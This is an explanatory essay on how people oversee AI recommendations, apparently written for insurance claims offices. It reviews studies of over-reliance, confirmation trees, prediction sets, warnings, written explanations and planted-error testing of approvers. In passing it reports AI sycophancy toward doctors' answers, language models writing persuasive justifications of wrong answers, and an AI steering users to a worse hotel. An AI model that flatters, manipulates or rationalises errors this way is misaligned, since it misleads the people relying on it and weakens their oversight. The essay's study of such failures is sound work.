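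Because the second group had recorded first answers, Everett and colleagues could also see where the consultation did harm. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used the same kind of comparison and found that doctors seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. Neither trial included planted errors, so they are better evidence of how a good system performs in ordinary use than of what happens when it fails.

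Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' answers could influence the model. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. Without a doctor's answers, the figure was 3 per cent. This resembles the sycophancy described earlier, and it is why the third step requires a recommendation made without the approver's answer.

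### The hybrid confirmation tree

An office can give the disagreement to someone else instead of asking one person to weigh her own answer against the AI's. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside auditor or a committee examine conflicts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a simple version called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by judging the case without seeing either answer.

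Let p<sub>H</sub> be the chance that a person is right and p<sub>AI</sub> the chance that the AI is right. Assume that both people are equally accurate, that there are two possible answers, and that nobody's errors are related to anyone else's. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

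accuracy = p<sub>H</sub>p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)p<sub>AI</sub>p<sub>H</sub>

With people who are right 70 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the calculation is:

| First person | AI | Share of cases | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 14% × 0.7 = 9.8% |
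| Wrong | Right | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 24% × 0.7 = 16.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0% |
| All cases | | 100% | 82.6% |

The tree is slightly better than the AI alone and much better than one person alone. It needs a second person in 38 per cent of cases. In another 6 per cent, the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, and nobody reviews it.

The 6 per cent figure is correct only if errors are unrelated. If the approver and the AI tend to miss the same policy clauses, they will agree on wrong answers more often, in up to 20 per cent of cases with these accuracies. The tree can also be less accurate than a very good AI. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, the tree would be right 86.8 per cent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, identifies conditions in which the tree does worse than both the AI alone and a majority vote among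 people.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had judged the same cases unaided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The share of cases that needed a tiebreaker was 22 to 49 per cent in the main results, although the supplementary figures include a colonoscopy dataset at 20 per cent.

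The tree therefore used more labour than the method it outperformed. Nobody tested it in live use, where a first approver might take less care knowing that a colleague would settle any conflict, and a tiebreaker might take more care knowing that the case was disputed. Berger and colleagues suggest making the most skilled staff the tiebreakers, since they would then handle only the disputed cases.

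The tree does worst when the AI is wrong. In conflicts where the first person was right and the AI was wrong, tiebreakers sided against the AI 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who directly received wrong advice rejected it 80 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the advised people, because they had already found the right answer and only had to keep it, while the tiebreakers had to find it for themselves. A rate of 47 per cent is close to guessing, which suggests that many of these cases were hard for people too.

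The formula also shows why the tree loses so much accuracy when the AI is wrong. In those cases the tree is right only if both people are right, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70 per cent for one person alone. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so it is right 91 per cent of the time. In the ten datasets, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

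An office that adopted the tree could truthfully say that no advice had influenced either person's judgement, but not that the AI's errors had no effect on the claimant. If the first approver would pay but the AI wrongly recommends refusal, a mistake by the second approver means the office refuses a claim that the first approver alone would have paid. In the worked example, this happens in 4.2 per cent of all cases (0.14 × 0.3).

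### What a first judgement proves

Evidence of timing can matter in law, as it did in a Colombian ruling on when a judge had consulted ChatGPT. But a locked entry protects only the first judgement, and many of Agudo's participants later abandoned theirs.

The two answers are most informative when the approver enters "pay", sees a recommendation to refuse, and still pays. If the first entry was a real judgement, the office has good evidence that the recommendation didn't change the outcome of that claim. If she switches to refusing, the recommendation is the likely cause, though she might have changed her mind anyway. Her explanation of the change has the same weakness as any other account of her own reasons. Having to write an explanation also makes accepting the advice more work than rejecting it, which may lead her to keep some wrong answers.

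All this assumes that the approver's first judgement is close to the one she would have made without advice, but earlier advice can influence it. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants who used the skewed tool gradually chose dengue more often in their first answers, before they saw the advice for that case. With the balanced tool, they gradually chose it less often. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plans, and the sample was small, so the result is only suggestive. But an approver who has seen the system recommend refusing hundreds of late claims may well enter "refuse" on the next one before seeing its advice. Although her entry shows what she would have decided without the recommendation on that claim, it doesn't show what she would have decided if she had never used the system.

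An approver may also treat the first answer as a formality and enter whatever comes to mind, because she knows that the recommendation is one click away and that she can still change her answer. The veterinary study shows how hard this could be to detect. The form started with "no" for all 33 findings, and only about 7 per cent of the findings were present. Someone who left the form untouched without looking at an X-ray would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, more often than the radiologists were. The radiologists clearly did look, since they reported most of the findings that were present. But in an office where nearly every claim deserves payment, approvers could record thousands of accurate first judgements without reading the claims.

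Removing the default answers would help a little, and so would requiring a reason that refers to a specific document. Making the first judgement final on a small random share of files, without telling approvers in advance which ones, would help more. Approvers would then have a reason to take every first answer seriously. The office would also get a random set of decisions made without the current advice, which it could compare with the rest.

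The hardest problem to fix may arise when an AI system has already prepared the file. In the Allianz process, the claims professional receives a summary of what the AI agents decided. Removing the recommendation from such a summary would not make her judgement independent. If the summary wrongly states that no storm reached the address, she will probably enter "refuse" before she sees any advice. The recommendation to refuse will then seem to confirm her judgement independently, her answer will stay the same, and the record will count the case as initial agreement. To avoid this, she would have to form her first judgement from the claim form, the policy and the weather records, which takes the time that the summary was meant to save.

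## Choosing which advice to show and in what form

An approver who records her own judgement first still sees the advice afterwards, and some people then abandon a correct answer. How often this happens may depend on the form of the advice. An office can show one recommendation or several options, and can add a confidence level, reasons, or a warning that the system makes mistakes. It can also require a pause, or show advice only on request or only on some files.

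### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing several options protects an approver from a bad recommendation, and found no such benefit among 228 American critical care physicians. Several options might help because they are more likely than a single recommendation to include a good one, and because the approver has to choose between them herself.

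Physicians treating sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each patient, the AI system finds the 100 most similar cases in a hospital database, calculates the death rate among them under each of twelve treatment plans, and ranks the plans by that rate.

The researchers wrote six difficult cases from real patients' records, and each physician decided four to six of them. They randomly assigned each physician to see the plan with the lowest risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician saw no advice on one randomly chosen case. Five experts had rated every possible plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that case was rated higher.

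| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians shown one recommended treatment did far better than if they had always followed it. But physicians who ignored every recommendation would have chosen optimally about 47 per cent of the time, so the advice can account for at most the nine points above that. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither of the other formats differed significantly from no advice. The only significant difference was between showing one recommended treatment and showing options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had planned to compare the experts' full ratings, from 1 to 7, instead of the share of optimal choices. That analysis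 gave the same pattern, but the difference between the two formats was only just significant.

A further analysis suggests that physicians had difficulty telling good recommendations from poor ones. The plans form a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, so a physician can choose a plan one step away from the recommended one. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations.

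They were more selective about neighbouring plans, which might, for example, keep the recommended fluids but change the vasopressors. They chose a neighbouring plan less often than unaided physicians did when the recommendation was good (21.3 per cent compared with 48.7) and more often when it was poor (38.8 per cent compared with 25.5). When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

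The rise from 25.5 to 38.8 per cent, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the contrast between good and poor recommendations is much too large to be explained that way. Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis after collecting the data. They think disagreeing with the AI led physicians to reassess the patient. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

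The lists worked less well. Physicians shown options to consider chose a listed plan more than twice as often as unaided physicians, whether the list was good or poor. Those shown options to avoid stayed away from listed plans even when the list wrongly included a good one. Some physicians also found conflicting options confusing.

If poor recommendations did lead physicians to better plans, faulty advice can sometimes help, and an office estimating harm can't safely assume that it never does. But this depends on the recommendation being close to a good decision. An approver who can only pay or refuse has no option close to the recommended one. An approver who sets an amount can choose a nearby figure, but moving part of the way towards a recommendation that is too low costs the claimant money.

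The experiment covered only difficult cases, and expert ratings may not match what would have happened to the patients. Lists may also work better for other tasks. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases.

### Sets that restrict the approver's choice

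An office can also require the approver to choose from the list. Straitouri and colleagues call such a list a prediction set and propose a way to limit how often it causes counterfactual harm, meaning a worse decision than the same person would have made alone.

Suppose an approver must identify the cause of water damage. The AI system scores wear and tear at 0.55, storm at 0.30, flood at 0.10 and a burst pipe at 0.05. The set always contains the highest-scoring cause. It also contains every other cause that scores at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold that the office chooses:

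| Threshold λ | Lowest score admitted | Causes the approver may choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Wear and tear |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Wear and tear, storm |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | Wear and tear, storm, flood |
| 1 | 0 | All four |

If λ is 0.75 and the true cause is a storm, the set excludes two wrong answers, which should make the right one easier to find. But if the true cause is a flood, the set excludes the right answer, so even an approver who would have recognised it has to give a wrong one.

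To calculate the harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong options never makes a person miss a right answer that is still in the set. The set then causes harm only when the approver would have been right alone and the set excludes the right answer. An office can count such cases using past decisions that people made without advice, so it can estimate the harm before showing anyone a set. To keep the average rate of harm at or below a limit α, it chooses a λ for which:

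(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past files, and k is the number that people decided correctly but for which the set would have excluded the right answer. With 999 files and a limit of 5 per cent, k can be at most 49. Raising λ enlarges the sets, so they exclude the right answer less often. The limit applies on average to future files that resemble the past ones, so it guarantees nothing for any particular claimant.

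Nobody can test this assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity, because it compares what the same person would have decided on the same file with two different sets. A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, concerns only people's chance of being right. It requires that, for any given file, this chance is at least as high with a smaller set as with a larger one, provided that both contain the right answer. An office can check this by giving different sets to different people. The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm:

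share right alone, with the right answer excluded ≤ harm ≤ that share + share wrong alone, with the right answer included

The upper limit holds because, when the right answer is in the set, people make errors no more often than they would alone. The number of those decisions that the set turns from right to wrong therefore can't exceed the number people would get wrong without it. If the two shares are 2 and 15 per cent, the harm is between 2 and 17 per cent. Straitouri and colleagues often found a large gap between the two limits in their experiments.

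Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs that people had to match to one of 16 labels. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. A harm limit of 1 per cent ruled out the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, so keeping to the limit meant more errors overall. This trade-off appeared in simulated decisions and in 194,407 real decisions by people who had used the sets. The method treats all errors as equally serious, and the researchers warn that a low average could hide greater harm to some groups.

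In the later sepsis experiment, a binding list would have made physicians' choices worse. If they had always chosen from the options they were given to consider, only about 31 per cent of their choices would have been optimal, compared with 47 per cent unaided. Nobody had set the length of those lists to limit harm, so the experiment doesn't test that method. An office that only pays or refuses claims would gain nothing from a binding set, because the set would either include both options or leave the decision to the AI.

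### Stated confidence and warnings

A confidence level is useful if it shows the approver which recommendations to check. In the 2026 trial described earlier, AI-trained physicians reasoned better when they also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy. A single accuracy figure for the whole system is less informative and can mislead. In the earlier fraud example, the system is 95 per cent accurate but about 28 per cent of its flags are right, and an approver looking at a flag needs the second figure.

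Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether the wording matters. They asked 175 students to classify pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of cells. Beforehand, some students read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and some read neither.

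On the ten pictures with wrong advice, the students' error rates were 13 per cent in the "20 per cent wrong" group, 20 per cent in the "80 per cent correct" group and 29 per cent in the group without a figure. Emphasising errors led to fewer mistakes than giving no figure, but the difference was significant only in the second half of these pictures. The difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. When asked afterwards, students without a figure put the system's error rate at 22 per cent on average, close to the true 17 per cent, yet they had followed its wrong advice most often.

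A general warning also reduced the harm from faulty advice but did not remove it. In a second experiment, with 198 people, some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. They misclassified about 17 per cent of the pictures with wrong advice, compared with about 30 per cent for the others. They also repeated the AI's mistake less often after it was switched off. But in a third experiment, people who had read the warning and then used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

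In the first experiment, the statements about accuracy did not make students worse on pictures where the advice was right, but most of these pictures were so easy that the students hardly needed advice. On harder tasks, a warning might also lead people to reject good recommendations. A warning failed with the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul's experiment, who had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory system, whereas the students could see the correct answer by looking carefully.

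### Reasons in prose

Written reasons can help an approver check a recommendation, but they can also give her a ready-made argument for accepting it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a health innovation competition. They made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some with both a recommendation and written reasons. The reasons made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

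*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on the same experiment, reports that when the AI based its recommendation on subjective criteria, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. The reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria, which people could check against facts. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. People who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection were more likely to overrule it, especially when they saw reasons. Looking more closely may have led them to overrule it, or they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

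The increase in compliance did the most damage when the AI wrongly recommended rejection. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article on a later version of the research, Wright (2026) reports that written reasons led people to reject substantially more entries that an expert panel would have passed. Wright quotes the researchers as saying that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. According to the 2025 conference abstract, however, advice beat unaided screening both with and without reasons. The two accounts differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but neither reports that adding reasons improved decisions.

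Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology vendor's summary, adds that the reasons led people to pass fewer weak entries. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a claims office, more wrong refusals and fewer wrong payments would benefit the insurer and harm claimants. The study also measured quality by the opinions of four experts, and nobody knows which innovations would have succeeded.

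A language model's reasons can be persuasive without being the basis for its recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates both by predicting text, so the reasons are a plausible justification and not a record of how it reached the answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) tested models instructed to explain wrong answers. The models often made the wrong answers look right by reframing the question or selecting favourable details. An office could create the same problem by having one system recommend refusal and then asking a language model to write the reasons.

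Some experiments did not find that explanations make people more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, though the estimate was only just distinguishable from no effect. They did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice, so the result does not show that explanations helped people recognise it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned technical explanations into stories. Around nine in ten users found the stories more convincing than the originals, but the stories did not affect whether users agreed with the AI.

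Explanations can change how people reach a decision even when they don't change the decision itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations had no significant effect on how often users accepted advice or on their confidence. But eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, though three participants missed the explanations entirely. An approver who reads the explanation instead of the file may make the same decisions as before when the advice is good, but miss more errors when it is faulty.

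Reasons that cite a particular clause or document may be safer because an approver can check them quickly. Okoone reports that the innovation study's researchers also suggest showing reasons for and against a recommendation. This could draw attention to facts that a one-sided argument leaves out, but every file would then include an argument for the wrong answer.

### Pauses, questions and advice on request

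Some designs try to make the approver think before she accepts a recommendation by having her wait for the advice or answer a question about the case. The experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues, mentioned earlier, included a version with a delay and one in which people had to ask for the advice. Taken together, these two versions and the one in which people answered first reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately. A delay gives an approver time to think about the file but doesn't ensure that she does.

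Adding a question that makes people stop and think doesn't necessarily improve a warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI steered people towards a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative. Without a warning, 50 per cent chose it, compared with 13 per cent when a warning appeared during the conversation. Results for the version with the question did not differ significantly from those for either no warning or the simpler warning. The experiment therefore supports warning people during the conversation, but doesn't show whether the question weakened the warning.

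Showing advice only on request lets an approver decide many files without it, and gives the office a log of which recommendations she opened. But people may not ask when they most need help, or may ask for some kinds of information and avoid others. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave people acting as lenders an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. Yet when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

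This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial, which suggests that participants preferred not to know about the discrimination. In another experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when they would have made their decisions more accurate. In an office with targets for refusing claims, approvers could similarly open the fraud score but not the reasons behind it. The office could leave the recommendation optional but require approvers to open the reasons before relying on it.

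### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

An office may be able to predict where its AI system will do badly. Sivaraman and colleagues compared the sepsis system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 past patients. They estimated statistically that patients would have had better outcomes overall if doctors had followed the system. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. For these patients, the doctors' decisions had slightly better estimated outcomes, but the difference could be due to chance.

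Severe illness alone did not predict a similar drop. An office therefore can't assume that the cases that look most serious are the ones where advice will mislead. It has to test which features of a file are associated with errors, and keep testing as the system or the claims change.

The sepsis experiment is evidence against automatically withholding advice on such files. Its six cases were of this difficult kind, and a physician who always followed the recommendation would have done much worse than one who worked alone. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation did at least as well as they did unaided, and perhaps better. An office should therefore compare decisions made with and without the advice on these files, and not only compare the AI's accuracy with that of its approvers.

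If the office withholds advice only on difficult claims, an approver will soon learn what a blank space means, and may take more care or refer the claim to a colleague. When she decides such a claim herself, she does so without seeing a recommendation for it, but the office can't use these decisions to estimate how she would decide ordinary claims without advice.

### Developers' rules for advice

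Many offices will use a general-purpose language model, whose developer has its own rules for how the model should advise people. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what a user does. It also forbids them to manipulate users or conceal relevant facts to steer users towards an agenda of the models' own. Anthropic, in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, asks the model to convey no more and no less confidence than it has, to avoid manipulation, and to be honest about its mistakes.

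These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way. No experiment described here compared approvers advised by a model that followed such rules with approvers advised by one that didn't. The benefit the physicians got from accuracy ratings is some reason to expect that stating uncertainty would help, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

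Banning manipulation would probably help less. In the innovation study, the model's reasons made screeners more likely to follow its advice, even though nobody had told it to manipulate them. A model that reports its own mistakes can help only if it detects them, and an approver who has already refused a claim needs a way to reopen it when the correction arrives.

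## Testing approvers with planted errors

An office has to find out whether its approvers catch errors, whatever form of advice it chooses. It already records how often they override the system, and probably how long they take, but neither figure is a good measure of how independently they decide.

Suppose two approvers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. The first reads every file and rejects those 30. The second reads nothing, but rejects 30 at random because she thinks that never overriding the system would look bad. On average, she catches about one of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent. The office could tell them apart only if it knew which recommendations were wrong, and it needs approvers because it usually doesn't know that.

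### The override rate for RisCanvi

The figures for RisCanvi, the Catalan system that rates prisoners' risk, are hard to interpret for this reason. The Spanish magazine Telos cites a newspaper's count that prison staff went against the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900 times. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites a Catalan justice official who said that the staff's rating matches the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases. He also said that the result guides decisions without determining them, which could be true even with that much agreement.

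Agudo and colleagues contrast the 3.2 per cent with the system's poor record on prisoners it rated high-risk, only 18 per cent of whom reoffended. The screen doesn't display that figure, so the staff probably don't know it. The contrast doesn't prove that they approve many bad ratings, because a high-risk rating can be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend, provided that other prisoners reoffend less.

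High ratings are also in the minority. *Informe Tiresias*, an audit of the algorithm, found that most assessments gave a low risk for every outcome, and that incidents were usually rare. Violence inside the prison followed 13.2 per cent of assessments within six months, and self-harm followed 1.6 per cent. Staff who judged each prisoner independently would therefore often agree with a low rating. If a tenth of the ratings were high and staff overrode only those, an agreement rate of 96.8 per cent would mean that they had overruled about a third of the high ratings.

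Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoner and enter up to 43 risk factors, from which the program calculates the rating. A colleague who then confirms the rating may be agreeing with their assessment as much as with the algorithm. The count is also dated. It comes from 2021, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

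High agreement may also reflect what an employer demands. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal documents from naviHealth, whose algorithm predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. According to the article, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. An approver in that position could recognise a wrong recommendation and follow it anyway.

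### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Review times can be stronger evidence, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure acceptable. Former employees said that doctors signed off the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

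Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx does not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

No court has yet decided how Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the patients' case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It also accepted Cigna's unrebutted evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In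 Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people.

If the 1.2-second average is right, most of those denials can't have involved a doctor reading the file. But the average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. It would be the same if doctors spent 0.2 seconds on 199 claims out of 200 and a little over three minutes on the other. A quick denial can also be correct, since checking a code against a list takes no medical judgement. Long review times prove even less, because an approver can leave a file open without reading it or spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree.

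### How a planted error works

Staff in the claims office could prepare a planted error by taking a closed claim and having two experienced colleagues each decide it independently, using the original documents. If the two agree, the office can be reasonably confident that their answer is right. Staff then attach a wrong recommendation, with a score and reasons in the system's usual format, and change the names and dates so that nobody recognises the claim.

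The system's own past mistakes are the best source of wrong recommendations, since invented ones may be too obvious. The office should also prepare closed claims with correct recommendations in the same way. Without them, an approver could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, or identify the tests by how the files look.

The software adds both kinds of test case to the approver's queue at random. When she decides one, it holds the decision so that no letter or payment goes out, then notifies her that it was a test. Planting an error in a live claim is riskier, because the software has to intercept her decision and a colleague has to decide the claim again with the original recommendation while the claimant waits. If the approver authorises an AI agent's actions, the test request should be for an action that does nothing when approved.

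Scoring should cover the approver's final amount and her reasons as well as whether she accepted the recommendation, because she can reject a planted amount but still choose a figure closer to it than she otherwise would have, or reach the right outcome but adopt the AI's false reason. To find out how much of her error rate is due to the advice, the office can have other approvers, chosen at random, decide the same claims without a recommendation and compare the error rates.

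Some recent experiments with AI advice, including those by Qazi and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues, were small planted-error tests. The participants were study volunteers working on cases the researchers had prepared. These experiments show that the method can expose failures, but not that a person's score predicts how she will perform in her job.

### Airport screening

Airports have tested security staff during routine work for decades. Threat image projection software stores X-ray images of weapons and explosives, and occasionally inserts one into the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, whether she raised the alarm or missed it. The passenger's bag never contained the object, so missing it doesn't let anything dangerous through.

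*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examines when such results are good enough to judge individuals. It recommends combining results over time to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of images that represents the threats a screener has to find. It also recommends allowing for how hard each threat is to spot, which depends on the object, the angle from which it appears, what lies on top of it and how full the bag is. An office would similarly have to allow for the difference in difficulty between spotting a mistyped amount and a misread policy clause.

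Airport screening suggests that secret tests are practical in daily work, but it provides little evidence about how well people resist bad advice. The screener has to notice an object, and nobody advises them that the bag is safe, whereas an approver has to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The software also has an exact record of what it inserted, but the right decision on an insurance claim may be open to dispute.

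### What sixty tests can show

Suppose an approver rejects all 60 of the errors planted in her queue. If her true rate of accepting such errors is a, the chance of rejecting all 60 is (1 − a)<sup>60</sup>. For a rate of 5 per cent, this is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6 per cent. Higher rates make this result even less likely, so the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that her rate is below about 5 per cent.

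A perfect score doesn't show that an approver's rate of accepting faulty recommendations is zero. An approver who accepts 2 per cent of them would still get a perfect score about 30 per cent of the time. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to 1 per cent, an approver would have to reject about 300 planted errors without a miss.

If she accepts 3 of the 60 planted errors, the best estimate of her acceptance rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 per cent. At those rates, she would accept about 3 to 42 of 300 real errors of the same difficulty.

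These ranges make it risky to rank individuals. If 20 approvers all have a true acceptance rate of 5 per cent and each is tested with 60 errors, on average one of them will get a perfect score and one or two will accept six or more errors. A manager who praised the perfect scorer and retrained those who accepted six or more would be responding to luck. Pooling all 1,200 tests would give a much better estimate for the office as a whole but would not describe any one approver.

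The calculation also assumes that the tests are alike and that one result doesn't affect the next. Suppose 50 of the 60 errors are typing mistakes, 10 require the approver to understand a clause, and all three she accepts are of the second kind. The overall figure of 5 per cent would then obscure the important weakness, which is that she accepted 3 of the 10 errors involving clauses. The interval for those errors runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

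### Discrimination and suspicion

A test of approvers needs correct recommendations as well as planted errors, because an approver who rejects more of the errors than her colleague may be better at recognising them or just more suspicious of everything. Raees and Papangelis quote one definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction. Their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

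Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two abilities. It treats each recommendation as producing some degree of suspicion in the approver, higher on average for faulty advice than for sound advice. She rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is:

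d′ = z(share of faulty advice rejected) − z(share of sound advice rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A larger d′ means an approver is better at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones. An approver who rejects 60 per cent of faulty and 10 per cent of sound recommendations has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. One who rejects 80 per cent of faulty and 24 per cent of sound recommendations has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.71 = 1.55. The two are about equally good at telling them apart, but the second has a lower threshold for rejecting a recommendation.

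The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are faulty, and adds a third approver who really does discriminate better:

| Approver | Faulty advice rejected | Sound advice rejected | d′ | Faulty recommendations accepted | Sound recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 12 | 97 |
| Second | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | 6 | 233 |
| Third | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 6 | 97 |

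The second approver accepts six fewer faulty recommendations than the first but rejects 136 more sound ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the recommendations are to refuse claims, she saves six claimants from a wrong refusal, but the insurer makes 136 payments it doesn't owe.

An office that counted only the planted errors would give the second and third approvers the same score. If it also paid a bonus for rejecting planted errors, the first approver could earn more by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at her job.

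Estimates of d′ from small tests are imprecise. With 60 faulty and 60 sound test cases, the margin of error is about half a unit either way, so one round of tests couldn't reliably distinguish the first approver from the third. The calculation also assumes that suspicion varies equally for faulty and sound advice. If it varies more for faulty advice, two approvers with the same d′ may not discriminate equally well. The office could check this by asking approvers to rate how sure they are of each decision, which would show their performance at several thresholds instead of one.

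### Objections and replies

Approvers may learn to spot the tests. A closed claim might cite an old version of a form, or the planted errors might all be of a kind the test's designer finds interesting. An approver who recognises a test will reject the advice in it, however she handles the other files. After a batch of files, the office can ask approvers to guess which were tests. If they do no better than chance, recognition is probably not inflating their scores. If they do better, the test files need to be made harder to recognise, and the earlier results are doubtful.

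A more serious difficulty is that people miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in crowded images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A later study by Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. An approver who rejects nearly all planted errors when they appear in a tenth of her files might therefore miss a much larger share of real errors if they appear in only one file in a hundred.

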